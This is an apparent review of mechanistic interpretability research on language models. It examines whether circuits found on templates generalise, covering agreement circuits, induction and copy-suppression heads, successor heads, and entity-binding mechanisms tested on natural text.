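Training a model with most of its weights set to zero produces smaller circuits. Wu and colleagues asked whether it also merges the circuits for different templates. They used existing models of Python code and two tasks: closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and telling what follows "else" from what follows "elif". All circuits contained about 5.2% of the model's edges.

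In the models with no limit on their activations, as the number of nonzero weights fell from 14.8 million to 0.9 million, average overlap between templates rose from 0.31 to 0.34 on quotation marks and from 0.36 to 0.45 on "else" and "elif". But overlap between the two unrelated tasks also rose, to about the same level as overlap between the quotation-mark templates. The sparser models may therefore just use the same parts for everything. Ordinary dense models scored 0.37 to 0.42, as high as most of the sparse ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that sparsity does not solve the problem.

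They call these overlaps low, but a Jaccard index of 0.37 between circuits of equal size means that each circuit shares 54% of its edges with the other. Two random sets of edges of the same size would score about 0.03. Whether 0.37 indicates separate mechanisms depends on how much two circuits differ when the mechanism is known to be the same.

### Circuits that can stand in for one another

Bayat Makou and colleagues measured that baseline by keeping the task fixed and varying only how common the words were in the Pile, the Pythia models' training data. In their main task, which tests copying, the model reads five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and should continue with the target. They sorted words into four frequency bands and added a control set that mixed the bands in natural proportions. They then extracted three circuits per condition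 from each of five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 75 circuits. The extraction method, ACDC, removes edges one by one if this changes the output by less than a threshold.

Circuits from the same word-frequency band differed almost as much as circuits from different bands. In Pythia-1.4b, the Jaccard index averaged 0.385 for repeated extractions within a band and 0.366 between bands. In the smallest model, the averages were 0.795 and 0.763. Word frequency had a detectable effect in every model, but most of the difference between two circuits was present even when frequency did not change.

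To find out whether the remaining difference mattered, the researchers ran a transfer test:

1. They collected the edges that appeared in all five conditions, which they call the universal core.
2. They added the edges found only in one band and recorded the gain in accuracy on that band.
3. They recorded the gain from the same edges on each of the other conditions.
4. They divided the average gain elsewhere by the gain on the edges' own band.

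The ratio of the edges' accuracy gain on other bands to their gain on their own band is near 1 if they help equally everywhere and near 0 if their effect is specific to their own band. In Pythia-1.4b, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and 0.733 on the others, a ratio of 0.97, while the same number of random edges added only 0.010. The ratio was lowest in the 70-million-parameter model, at 0.81, but that model could not do the task well to begin with. Edges found in only one band scored 0% on their own, and about nine in ten of them appeared in just one of the three extractions.

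The universal core was too strict a measure of what the circuits share. Alone, it reached 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. Adding every edge found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap to the full circuit in all four models above 70 million parameters. A likely reason is that larger models have several routes for the same information, and ACDC keeps different ones in different runs. An edge missing from one circuit may therefore belong to a route that the model uses all the time.

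The researchers also swapped activations at the last token between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted activation at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same when both prompts came from the same band. They call the whole pattern "phantom specialization".

### How much weight the negative result can bear

A finding of no difference is informative only if the method can detect real differences, so Bayat Makou and colleagues checked theirs on small transformers they trained on a task with two rules. Under one cue, the model had to copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the query, and under the other, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised list. Ablations confirmed that six of the trained models used different groups of components for the two rules, and in those models the method detected both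 the structural and the functional difference.

This control shows that the tests can detect a difference as large as the one between looking something up in the prompt and recalling it from memory, but subtler differences are harder to detect. The researchers calculate that the smallest advantage the transfer test could reliably detect for a circuit on its own band was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. They also treated each edge as one unit across all token positions and did not look at features inside a component, so they would miss any specialization by token position or by feature.

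The choice of ablation also matters here. When the researchers replaced outside activations with those from another prompt, edges helped their own band slightly more, by 1.6 to 2.9 points. Replacing the activations with zeros removed this advantage but also reduced the models above 160 million parameters to near-chance accuracy. With average activations, the advantage was not statistically significant, and the transfer ratio ranged from 0.66 to 0.96.

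Their smaller agreement experiment uses six-token prompts that vary the subject's frequency and place a noun of the opposite number between the subject and "is" or "are". Circuits from different frequency bands again differed in structure and transferred broadly, and the edges shared by most conditions recovered nearly all of the circuit's accuracy in all five models. On copying, circuits for rare words were larger and worked better on common words than circuits for common words did on rare ones, but on agreement the common-word circuits transferred better in four of the five models.

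So the same agreement mechanism seems to handle rare and common nouns. This is a useful step towards natural text, where many nouns are rare, but the sentence pattern stayed fixed, whereas Wu and colleagues varied it.

### Eighteen neurons and one head

Yao and colleagues started with pythia-1b's circuit for a single sentence pattern and asked how well it generalized to others. On prompts such as "The guard near the doctors", they measured the log of the ratio between the probabilities of the right and wrong verb forms. This agreement gap averaged 3.48, which makes the right form about 32 times as probable as the wrong one.

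The circuit has three stages. Ten MLP neurons at the subject are strongly active on plural nouns and close to zero on singular nouns and non-nouns, so the circuit marks only plurals. Head 13.7 carries this information to the last token, where three neurons promote the correct verb form and five suppress it. Ablating those five together increased the agreement gap by about a quarter.

To measure necessity, Yao and colleagues replaced the circuit's activations with averages, and the gap fell 78%, from 3.48 to 0.76. To measure sufficiency, they replaced its activations with those from the same sentence with a subject of the opposite number, and the gap went from 3.48 to −2.29. Changing the subject itself takes it to −3.48, so the circuit accounted for 83% of the full change. Intervening on the head and every MLP neuron in the same layers and positions, some 6,000 times as many neurons, gave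 83% for necessity and 88% for sufficiency.

The circuit is only part of the mechanism, and the researchers don't claim otherwise. They ranked neurons with an automated method, added a few by hand and pruned the result. A second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry grammatical number. The researchers left out the first MLP block because ablating it damages the model more generally.

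| Prompts | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase (used to find the circuit) | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| Subject only | The guard | 67% | 78% |
| WikiText | The walls of the nave | 73% | 82% |

These scores show that the same components matter in each pattern. To test whether they also carry grammatical number in the same form, Yao and colleagues inserted the circuit's activations from one pattern into another. Activations from relative clauses had a sufficiency of 95% and 97% in sentences with prepositional phrases, while activations from prepositional phrases had 72% and 78% in sentences with relative clauses. Activations from the bare "The guard" were much less effective in the longer patterns,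 at 53% to 59%.

### Natural sentences and a misplaced adverb

The last row of the table is a test on natural text, and the indirect-object circuit was never tested that way. Yao and colleagues collected 80 sentence openings from WikiText, a corpus of Wikipedia articles, half with plural subjects and half with singular. They wrote a counterpart for each by hand, such as "The origin of Imagism is" for "The origins of Imagism are". Where the original verb was in the past tense, they scored present-tense forms instead. The shortest openings have four words, and the longer ones include "The number of pilots licensed by the CAA to fly powered aircraft in 2005".

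Necessity of 73% and sufficiency of 82% are close to the template's scores. The 80 openings vary much more than the templates in vocabulary and length, but hardly more in structure. All begin with "The" and then the subject, and nearly all continue with a prepositional phrase, like the sentences used to find the circuit. The subject is therefore always the second word, a weakness the cabinet template shares. Yao and colleagues avoided this weakness by altering templates. Sufficiency stayed at 85% when they moved the subject with an opening such as "At the office,", and was 83% when they put an adjective before the subject.

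Adding an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", did break the circuit, reducing sufficiency to 42%. The model still performed well on these prompts, with an agreement gap of 3.70, slightly larger than usual. Inserting the opposite grammatical number into the circuit reduced the gap only to 0.56, so the model still favored the original verb form.

Yao and colleagues suggest that the eight neurons at the last token may be specific to predictions made directly after a noun phrase, and that other neurons might use the same number information to choose the verb after "often". They leave finding those neurons to later work. None of the 80 Wikipedia openings has an adverb after the noun phrase, so the natural-text score does not cover the one construction known to cause problems.

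### How far the three results conflict

Differences in what each group changed explain much of the disagreement. Wu and colleagues varied sentence structure and computed a circuit for every prompt in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. Bayat Makou and colleagues varied word frequency and computed each circuit from about a thousand prompts. Yao and colleagues also varied sentence structure, but they built one circuit and tested it elsewhere. They also used a different model and analyzed single neurons. Mechanisms could depend on sentence structure but not on word frequency, and Pythia-1B could have a more unified mechanism than GPT-2 small.

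The results of Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that a structural difference between circuits should not be treated as a functional one until it has been tested. This applies to the dense code models, whose overlaps of 0.37 to 0.42 between templates are close to the average of 0.385 for repeated extractions from a single band in Pythia-1.4b. It also applies to changes during training. In pythia-1b, two heads in layer 15 controlled agreement early on and head 13.7 took over later, while accuracy stayed at about 95% or higher. Yao and colleagues found that none of their models had the same three leading heads early in training and at the end.

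The lesson has limits, because the two groups in GPT-2 small shared almost no edges, far fewer than any overlap Bayat Makou and colleagues report for copying. Wu and colleagues also found high overlap within each group, so noise between prompts can't explain the difference between groups. Something about the sentence systematically changes which edges matter, as in the clusters Franco and colleagues found for indirect objects.

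Yao and colleagues' results are the best evidence against one circuit per template, since the model used a single head for prepositional phrases and both kinds of relative clause. But in all of those patterns the subject comes early and the model has to carry its number forward. The only pattern in which the subject is the last word had the lowest scores, and its activations transferred least well. This suggests that the two groups in GPT-2 small may differ in where the relevant noun stands. Yao and colleagues did not test anything like "The teachers that the parent", in which the verb must agree with the last noun and an earlier noun has the wrong number.

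But the adverb result supports Wu and colleagues' practical warning. An intervention that worked on five kinds of prompt failed to reverse the verb when the prompt had one more word, and nothing in the earlier scores predicted this failure.

### The experiment that would decide

Nobody has yet run the transfer test on Wu and colleagues' two groups of templates. Pythia-160M would be a good model to use, because that team and Bayat Makou and colleagues have both studied agreement in it. GPT-2 small would be another, because it shows the clearest split between the groups. The experimenter would first extract several circuits for each sentence pattern, each from a separate sample, to measure how much circuits vary when the pattern stays the same. They would then run each group's circuits on the other group's prompts and compare them with the full model on those prompts.

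Two details of scoring could decide the outcome. First, the test should keep only the edges in the circuit. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of each component in the universal core, its accuracy in Pythia-1.4b rose by 85 percentage points. An increase that large would make almost any circuit seem to transfer. Second, the experimenter should add up the effects over all prompts before dividing, because scores for single prompts vary widely. Wu and colleagues trace the most extreme scores to pairs of prompts for which the model's output barely differs.

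If each group's circuit recovers most of the model's performance on the other group, the model has one mechanism and the methods have found different parts of it. If each circuit works only on its own group, and adding its distinctive edges to the shared ones helps only that group, the templates use different mechanisms. A mixed result seems quite possible, in which the neurons that detect a plural noun transfer but the later parts do not. Inserting activations from one pattern into another, separately at the noun and at the last token, would reveal this. The experimenter should also compare patterns that have the noun in the same position, early or last. A circuit might fail to transfer between the two positions only because it moves information from an early noun, which is unnecessary when the noun comes last.

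The same comparison could be run on natural text, because agreement is common enough to supply many sentences of each kind. Switching one noun between singular and plural gives a usable pair if no other word has to change with it. Wikipedia sentences with an adverb before the verb would be a good first test, since Yao and colleagues' circuit should fail on them if the template result holds.

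## Copying heads: from random repeated tokens to web text

Researchers have tested a few attention heads, some that copy earlier tokens and some that stop the model from copying, on far more natural text than the 80 Wikipedia openings used for the agreement circuit. Yet they usually identify copying heads on prompts even more artificial than a template, such as random tokens that repeat. (The copying task of Bayat Makou and colleagues, with its random words, was a relative of this test.)

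### How an induction head works

In the indirect-object circuit, induction heads help locate the repeated name. Their more general use is to continue a sequence that has already occurred in the prompt. Suppose the prompt is "fork Tuesday blue river fork". Nothing about forks suggests a day of the week, but "Tuesday" followed "fork" last time, so an induction head raises the score of "Tuesday". As in that circuit, it relies on a previous token head in an earlier layer:

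1. At "Tuesday", the previous token head copies information about "fork" from one position back. The vector at "Tuesday" now contains both the token itself and the one before it.
2. At the second "fork", the induction head's query matches keys at positions that "fork" precedes, so the head attends to "Tuesday".
3. The induction head copies "Tuesday" to the output.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching), and it must raise that token's score (copying). The tokens are random so that none fits the context better than any other. In ordinary text such as "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a head might attend to "sat" merely because a verb fits well there.

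### The argument for ordinary text

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in language models of any size. By in-context learning they mean that a model predicts later tokens in a passage better than earlier ones. They measured it by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. (Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better.)

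Early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the difference grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models, which cannot contain the two-head circuit, showed neither the increase nor induction heads. When the researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer could match on the previous token, one-layer models developed in-context learning too. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated nearly all in-context learning. The researchers had no such ablations for their largest models and describe the evidence there as correlational.

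They also compared a model's predictions on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after this period. The model got much better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. It got worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". The researchers stress that this is only one passage, but the copying rule predicts the new mistake.

Some heads that pass the random-token test also do other things. In a 13-billion-parameter model, one of them attends to the corresponding word when a text repeats a sentence in another language. It scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying, while a head that repeats text literally scored 0.89 on copying. On made-up lines with category labels, another head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. So passing the test doesn't establish how much of what a head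 does on ordinary text is literal copying.

### Causal scrubbing on web text

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, checked the two-head account in detail on web text. Its method starts from the idea in Redwood's *Causal Scrubbing* that an explanation of a model implies which activations are irrelevant. The experimenter replaces all the irrelevant activations at once with activations from another input. If the explanation is right, the model should predict as well as before.

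*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* examines a model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs, run on OpenWebText. Two heads in the second layer looked like induction heads. The researchers scored the model's predictions only after tokens where repetition tends to help, meaning that what followed the token earlier in the passage improves on a prediction from general word-pair frequencies. They chose these tokens in advance, without checking whether repetition helped in a given passage.

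On this selection the loss was 0.160. It rose to 0.213 when the two heads received a different passage from the rest of the model. The difference of 0.053 is the heads' contribution, and the score of an explanation is the share of it that survives:

share recovered = (0.213 − loss under the explanation) / 0.053.

The first explanation was the standard account, in which the induction head's query depends only on the current token, its key only on the preceding token (through the previous token head), and the value it copies only on the token it attends to. When tested together, these claims recovered 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. The researchers then refined the account.

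| Explanation | Query alone | Key alone | Value alone | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard two-head account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Lets queries and keys use three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads unaltered | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Instead treats three of them as attending to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
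| Adds exceptions for the previous token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The first refinement brought the largest gain. First-layer heads often attend to the current token, which adds a transformed copy of it to the residual stream. This copy is irrelevant in the standard account, so scrubbing had replaced it with material from another passage.

The second refinement allows longer matches. The model splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". If both "D" and "urs" match an earlier passage, the evidence for "ley" is stronger than if only "urs" does. Later work is consistent with this. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) measured attention in the much larger Mistral-7B over 100 windows of 2,048 tokens and also found matches longer than one token. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer induction circuit can weigh partial matches, with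 exact matching as a limiting case.

The 91% came from letting four first-layer heads run normally, which doesn't explain what they do. Three of them mostly attend to copies of the current token anywhere in the passage. Since the first layer receives only the tokens themselves, attending to another copy of "Democratic" has the same result as attending to the current one. Treating the three heads that way gave a more specific explanation and still recovered 86%. The last few points came from places where the previous token head doesn't attend to the previous token. In "I've", for example, it skips the apostrophe and attends from "ve" to "I".

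The first score does not mean that induction is 35% of what these heads do. Replacing an input with one from the wrong passage can distort a head's output more than removing the input would. Also, of the 54 points between the first explanation and the last, 37 came from including additional routes by which the identities of the same nearby tokens reach the induction heads, and 14 came from longer matches. The rule "find an earlier match and copy what followed" transferred to web text, but the short list of components that carry it out did not. The researchers note that the recovered share is lower when they score all tokens, and that the heads probably have other functions.

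### A head that suppresses copies

The negative name movers look like a defect on the indirect-object template because they lower the score of the right answer. The strongest, head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, also does this on repeated random tokens, where researchers call such heads anti-induction heads. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied this head on OpenWebText and found one description of its behavior that covers both cases.

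In the phrase "All's fair in love and", the model's earlier layers predict another "love" because the word has just occurred. Head 10.7 attends to "love" and lowers its score, which leaves more probability for "war". In general, when earlier layers predict a token that already appeared in the passage, the head suppresses it. On the indirect-object template, the repeated token that earlier layers predict happens to be the right answer.

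McDougall and colleagues first looked at the 5% of positions where the head mattered most, which account for half of its benefit to the model. In a sample of these, 80% met their conditions for copy suppression. They then tested the description with an ablation that removes everything else the head does:

1. At each position, they estimated what the model was about to predict by reading the residual stream as if it were the final output. They kept the head's output from the 5% of earlier tokens with the highest predicted probability and replaced the rest with averages. In a passage of 400 tokens, that keeps 20.
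2. From what the head writes about each of those tokens, they kept only the part that lowers the score of that same token.

They measured the damage as the average KL divergence from the original model's predictions and compared it with the damage from replacing the head's whole output with its average:

share explained = 1 − (damage with only copy suppression kept) / (damage with the head removed).

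The description explained 76.9% of the head's effect. The first step alone preserved 95.2% of the effect and the second alone preserved 81.1%, so most of the unexplained part lies in what the head writes. In the 1% of positions where removing the head changed the predictions most, the description explained 88.1% of the effect.

The ablation keeps the head's real attention to the selected tokens, so it doesn't test whether the description predicts how strongly the head attends to each one. McDougall and colleagues say they can't explain precisely when the head suppresses a copy or by how much. Despite this limit, their account of the head is one of the few accounts of a component that cover a whole distribution of natural text.

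It also helps explain why removing all three name movers from the indirect-object circuit hardly hurts the model. The name movers' prediction of "Mary" triggers the negative heads, so without that prediction the negative heads largely stop pushing "Mary" down. Two negative heads account for 39% of the compensation in this way. The heads that take over the copying use a different mechanism.

### Heads that count

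Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "first" into "second". To test a head, they pass a single token, without a prompt, through the model's first MLP and then through the weights that determine what the head writes, and check whether the next item in the series scores higher than any other item. The test covers eight series, including numbers, months, letters and abbreviated days. A head counts as a successor head if it passes for more than half of the tokens. Such heads occur in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

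The test shows what a head would write if it attended only to "Monday", but it doesn't show how often the head attends to such a token in real text or what it writes when it attends to something else. To find out, Gould and colleagues studied the strongest successor head in Pythia-1.4B. They ran the model on 128 random 512-token passages from the Pile, replaced the head's direct contribution to the output with its average at every position, and sorted the cases in which the loss went up.

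Counting accounted for 38.2% of the head's benefit. It included citation numbers, where "[@B2]" earlier in an article helps the model predict the 3 in "[@B3]". Another 28.7% fitted none of the categories. The remaining third consisted of acronyms, copying, and items further along a series than the next one, such as "third" after "first". The acronyms were surprising, and no test on days and numbers could have revealed them. For example, after "known as the Medical Research Council Technology (", the head helps the model produce "MR".

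The categories rely on rules of thumb. A case counts as succession if the correct token comes next after any of the five tokens the head attends to most, so some cases may be coincidences. The totals also omit positions where the head made the prediction worse.

That omission is one reason not to rank the 38.2% against the 76.9% for copy suppression, which covers every change the head makes to the predictions, helpful or not. Redwood's 89% measures something else, the inputs that two heads need at selected tokens. But the percentages do support the limited generalisation that, in all three cases, the artificial test identified something the heads also do on web text. For the successor head, that behaviour accounted for well under half of its useful work. For head 10.7, templates and random tokens had revealed only a symptom, and researchers needed web text to find a description that explained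 it.

### Simplified heads on brackets and code

Researchers often describe a head using a simplified version of it, for instance one that keeps only the few directions along which its queries and keys vary most. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether such a version still behaves like the original when the inputs change.

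They began with synthetic strings of brackets, with 20 bracket types and up to ten levels of nesting. A small two-layer model learned to predict which bracket closes next. The researchers then simplified the model by keeping only the main directions computed from 1,000 training strings. With four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original stayed almost perfect, but the simplified model deviated considerably. A different simplification, which made the head attend only to its top choice, did slightly better than the original on strings nested more deeply than any in training. A simplified model can therefore make the original look better or worse at generalising than it is.

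Friedman and colleagues trained four-layer models to predict the next character in human-written Java functions. They then simplified one head at a time, keeping only 16 directions, and compared each version with the original on Java, JavaScript, PHP and Go. Agreement was consistently lower in the three new languages. The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the function, where simplifying a single head reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on a new language. This head behaves like an induction head, so the original model's copying depends on details that the 16 directions leave out.

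Deeper bracket nesting widened the gap between the simplified and original models on artificial strings, but it made no visible difference in Java. The researchers suggest that other features of the context in human-written code also indicate which bracket comes next, so a head that tracks depth less precisely has little effect. Such redundant cues can hide a fault in an explanation. Java and Go are both real code, so the drop on repeated words also means that results from one kind of natural text don't necessarily hold for others.

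### Which heads copy in natural text

Researchers still use repeated random tokens to find induction heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), for example, counts 13 to 15 of them in ordinary models of 1.7 billion parameters. But random tokens don't form meaningful words, which limits what the test can find.

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) describe a second type, concept-level induction heads, which attend to the ends of multi-token words and copy the whole word. These work in parallel with the familiar token-level heads, which are vital for copying nonsense, and handle tasks such as translating single words. When the researchers ablated the token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly. Prose can therefore engage heads that a random string would never engage, and Feucht and colleagues suggest that these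 concept-level heads may matter more for in-context learning in general.

It is less clear how often natural text calls for literal copying. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) scores heads by how far their behaviour in a particular context departs from their typical behaviour. Induction heads ranked in the bottom third on natural text, but on repeated text four of them showed the largest increases of any head. According to the paper, this is because natural text rarely contains the repetition they respond to. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) seems to suggest otherwise. Its training method ignores every token that a model could predict by finding the same pair of tokens earlier and copying the second one, which removed 31.7% of 41.7 billion training tokens.

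The two findings are compatible because the first measures how models respond, while the second counts opportunities to copy. Many of the recurring pairs must be phrases like "of the", which a model can complete without looking back. The 31.7% figure is better read as an upper limit on how often exact copying of this kind gives the right token than as an estimate of how often models rely on it.

The broader claim about in-context learning has weakened. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose outputs represent the task that a prompt's examples illustrate, such as giving a word's opposite. Ablations indicated that the function vector heads drive in-context learning. The two sets barely overlap, although heads in each score fairly high on the measure for the other. A high score on random repeats is therefore poor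 evidence that a head matters for learning a task from examples. This doesn't directly refute Olsson and colleagues, whose claim was about the general fall in loss over a passage, which they distinguished from learning a task.

Evidence for the importance of induction heads is strongest on synthetic sequences. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), ablating all induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial token sequences, while ablating the same number of other heads made little difference. The natural-language test used one simple sentence construction. Removing a single induction head has less consistent effects. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed only the top induction head from several small models and tested them on synthetic copying. The effect was clear in three models and weak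 or absent in the GPT-2 family, and removing the MLP in the same layer did at least comparable damage.

Repetition that looks the same in a model's output may have more than one cause. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) compared the repetition that small and medium models fall into after natural-language prompts with the repetition the same models produce when examples set a pattern. The two kinds differed in the probabilities of the repeated tokens, which heads were active, and how the output changed when the researchers altered how the model samples its next token.

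## Entity binding: from two pairs to long passages

An induction head can copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, but that isn't enough to answer many questions about a passage. If a passage includes "Pete loves jam" and "Ann loves pie", the answer to "Who loves pie?" comes before "pie", so copying the word after it would not help. The model has to track which person goes with which food. Researchers call this entity binding, and their account of it changed as their prompts grew from two pairs to twenty.

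### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, worked mainly with LLaMA-30b, a model with 30 billion parameters. In their main task, one sentence places Alice in the capital city of France and the next places Bob in the capital city of Thailand. When the question is where Bob lives, the model should answer "Bangkok". They propose that the model gives each pair an abstract label, which they call a binding ID:

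1. The activations at "Alice" and at "France" each contain the word itself and the first ID.
2. The activations at "Bob" and at "Thailand" each contain the word itself and the second ID.
3. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose ID matches Bob's.

One prediction of this account is factorizability. The activations at "France" should contain nothing relevant except the country and its ID, so replacing them with the activations at the first country of another prompt should change Alice's country but not Bob's. The researchers found this when they made the replacement and held the rest of the passage's activations fixed.

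The other prediction is position independence, which means that the model matches IDs wherever the activations are in the text. LLaMA uses rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates the queries and keys in its attention layers by an angle that depends on position. An experimenter can therefore change a word's apparent position without altering its activations. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the apparent positions of the two people, or of the two countries, the answers hardly changed, apart from a general preference for whichever country seemed to come later.

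The IDs also behave like vectors that the model adds to its representation of each word. The researchers estimated the difference between the second ID and the first by averaging over 500 samples, which cancels out the particular names and countries. When they used this difference to swap the two countries' IDs, the model paired Alice with Thailand and Bob with France, and its accuracy on the original pairing fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the people's IDs as well restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

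These vectors transferred between tasks, though not equally well. On capital-city prompts with three pairs, the researchers replaced the IDs with ones estimated from other prompts. Accuracy was 88% with IDs from the same task, 87% with IDs from prompts that list all the people before all the countries, 80% with IDs from sentences about favourite foods, and 71% with IDs from sentences about coloured shapes. It was only 47% with IDs from short biographies adapted from an existing dataset, compared with 33% for guessing. The biographies are the closest of these to natural text, but their low score is hard to interpret because the method assumes each attribute is a single token, while each biography is about a sentence long.

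Binding IDs did not explain one multiple-choice format. The prompt labels each option with a letter, such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", and then presents a film review to classify. LLaMA-30b could not do the task in this order, so Feng and Steinhardt used a 13-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. They copied in activations from a prompt with the two letters swapped, but only those at the end of each line, such as those at "ative" and the white space after it. The option and its place in the list are the same in both prompts, so this should change nothing if the model relies on binding IDs. But the model almost completely switched to the new pairing of letters and options. The activations at the end of an option therefore seem to contain its letter as well, which the researchers call direct binding.

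### The positional account

Order still matters even though binding is position-independent. In Feng and Steinhardt's account, a pair's ID is in effect its number in the list, which stays with the activations when their apparent position changes. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), which reviews this research, describes binding IDs as tags shared by the members of a group and order IDs as tags marking the group's place in the list.

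Later researchers developed this idea into a positional account of retrieval. On this account, the model uses "pie" to work out which clause the question refers to, say the second, and then reads the answer from the second clause. (Some of them call this kind of retrieval a lookback.)

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) point out in *Mixing Mechanisms* that the evidence came mostly from small prompts. In studies with two or three groups of entities, a positional mechanism explained the model's behaviour well, but these studies asked only about the last item in each group. In studies with seven groups, a positional mechanism reproduced much less of the behaviour. Small prompts are poorly suited to revealing a weakness in the middle of a list, because a list of two groups has no middle and a list of three has only one group there.

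### One patch, three possible answers

Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed pairs of prompts on which the positional mechanism and two alternatives give different answers.

| Prompt | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Clause 3 | Clause 4 | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann loves ale | Joe loves jam | Pete loves pie | Tim loves tea | What does Tim love? |
| Second | Joe loves ale | Ann loves pie | Pete loves jam | Tim loves tea | What does Ann love? |

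They patched the residual stream at the last token from the second prompt into the original, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. At that point, the vector contains information about where to look but not yet the answer itself. The model's response reveals what kind of information it is:

- If the vector contains the number of the clause, which is two for Ann in the second prompt, the model reads the second clause of the original and answers "jam". This is the positional mechanism.
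- If it contains the word from the question, "Ann", the model finds Ann's clause in the original and answers "ale". This is the lexical mechanism.
- If it contains a pointer to the answer in the second prompt, "pie", the model finds "pie" in the original and gives that answer. This is the reflexive mechanism.
- If the patch has no effect, the model still answers "tea".

The architecture gives a reason for the reflexive mechanism. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so in "Tim loves tea" the vector at "Tim" cannot contain anything about "tea". The model therefore can't answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name marked with "tea". It can instead store a pointer to "Tim" at "tea" and recover this pointer when "tea" occurs again in the question.

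The patch with "pie" doesn't show whether the vector contains a pointer to the answer or the answer itself. To test this, the researchers changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", a word absent from the original prompt. Patching at the same layer did not make the model answer "cod", but patching one layer later did. Since the model can output a word that the prompt lacks, the failure at the earlier layer suggests that the vector there contained a pointer with nothing to point to in the original prompt.

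### From three groups to twenty

The experiments covered nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, and ten tasks, such as identifying who played what music on which instrument. With 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined nearly all answers when it pointed to the first or last group, but only about 20% when it pointed to the middle of the list.

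The other two mechanisms made up part of the difference. The lexical mechanism mattered most when the answer came last in its clause, and the reflexive mechanism mattered most when the answer came first. Many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the one the positional mechanism pointed to. So the model still had some information about position in the middle of the list, but it was too imprecise to pick out one group.

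The patch deliberately makes the three mechanisms point to different groups, so the 20% does not measure the model's accuracy. In an ordinary prompt, all three point to the same group. When the researchers made the positional mechanism and one of the others point to the same answer, the model consistently gave that answer.

A prompt with more groups is also longer, so either the number of groups or the length could cause the blurring. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested two models on every number of groups from 3 to 20, and the positional mechanism's influence in the middle of the list declined as the number rose. They then padded the shorter lists with filler to match the length of a 20-group prompt. The results stayed close to those without padding, so the number of entities matters more than the length of the text, at least up to that length. Probes also distinguished the middle groups less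 accurately as the list grew.

### The combined formula

To describe how the mechanisms combine, the researchers wrote the score of each group as a sum. Let p, l and r be the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to, so that in the example p = 2, l = 1 and r = 3. The score of group i is

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex(l) · [i = l] + w_ref(r) · [i = r].

Here N is a bell curve centred on p, and a square bracket equals 1 if the equation inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The positional term therefore raises the scores of neighbouring groups too, while each of the others raises the score of one group only. The width of the bell curve depends on the place in the list,

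σ = α(p/n)² + β(p/n) + γ,

where n is the number of groups. The researchers estimated the weights and α, β and γ from patched runs. With 20 groups there are 8,000 combinations of p, l and r. They averaged the model's predictions over 150 patches for each combination, fitted the formula to 70% of the combinations and tested it on combinations they had held out.

They scored the fit with Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 when two probability distributions are identical and 0 when they do not overlap. For the smallest Gemma model on the music task, the formula averaged 0.95. The positional account alone, which puts all the probability on group p, averaged 0.44, lower than the average of about 0.5 for a uniform distribution over the groups.

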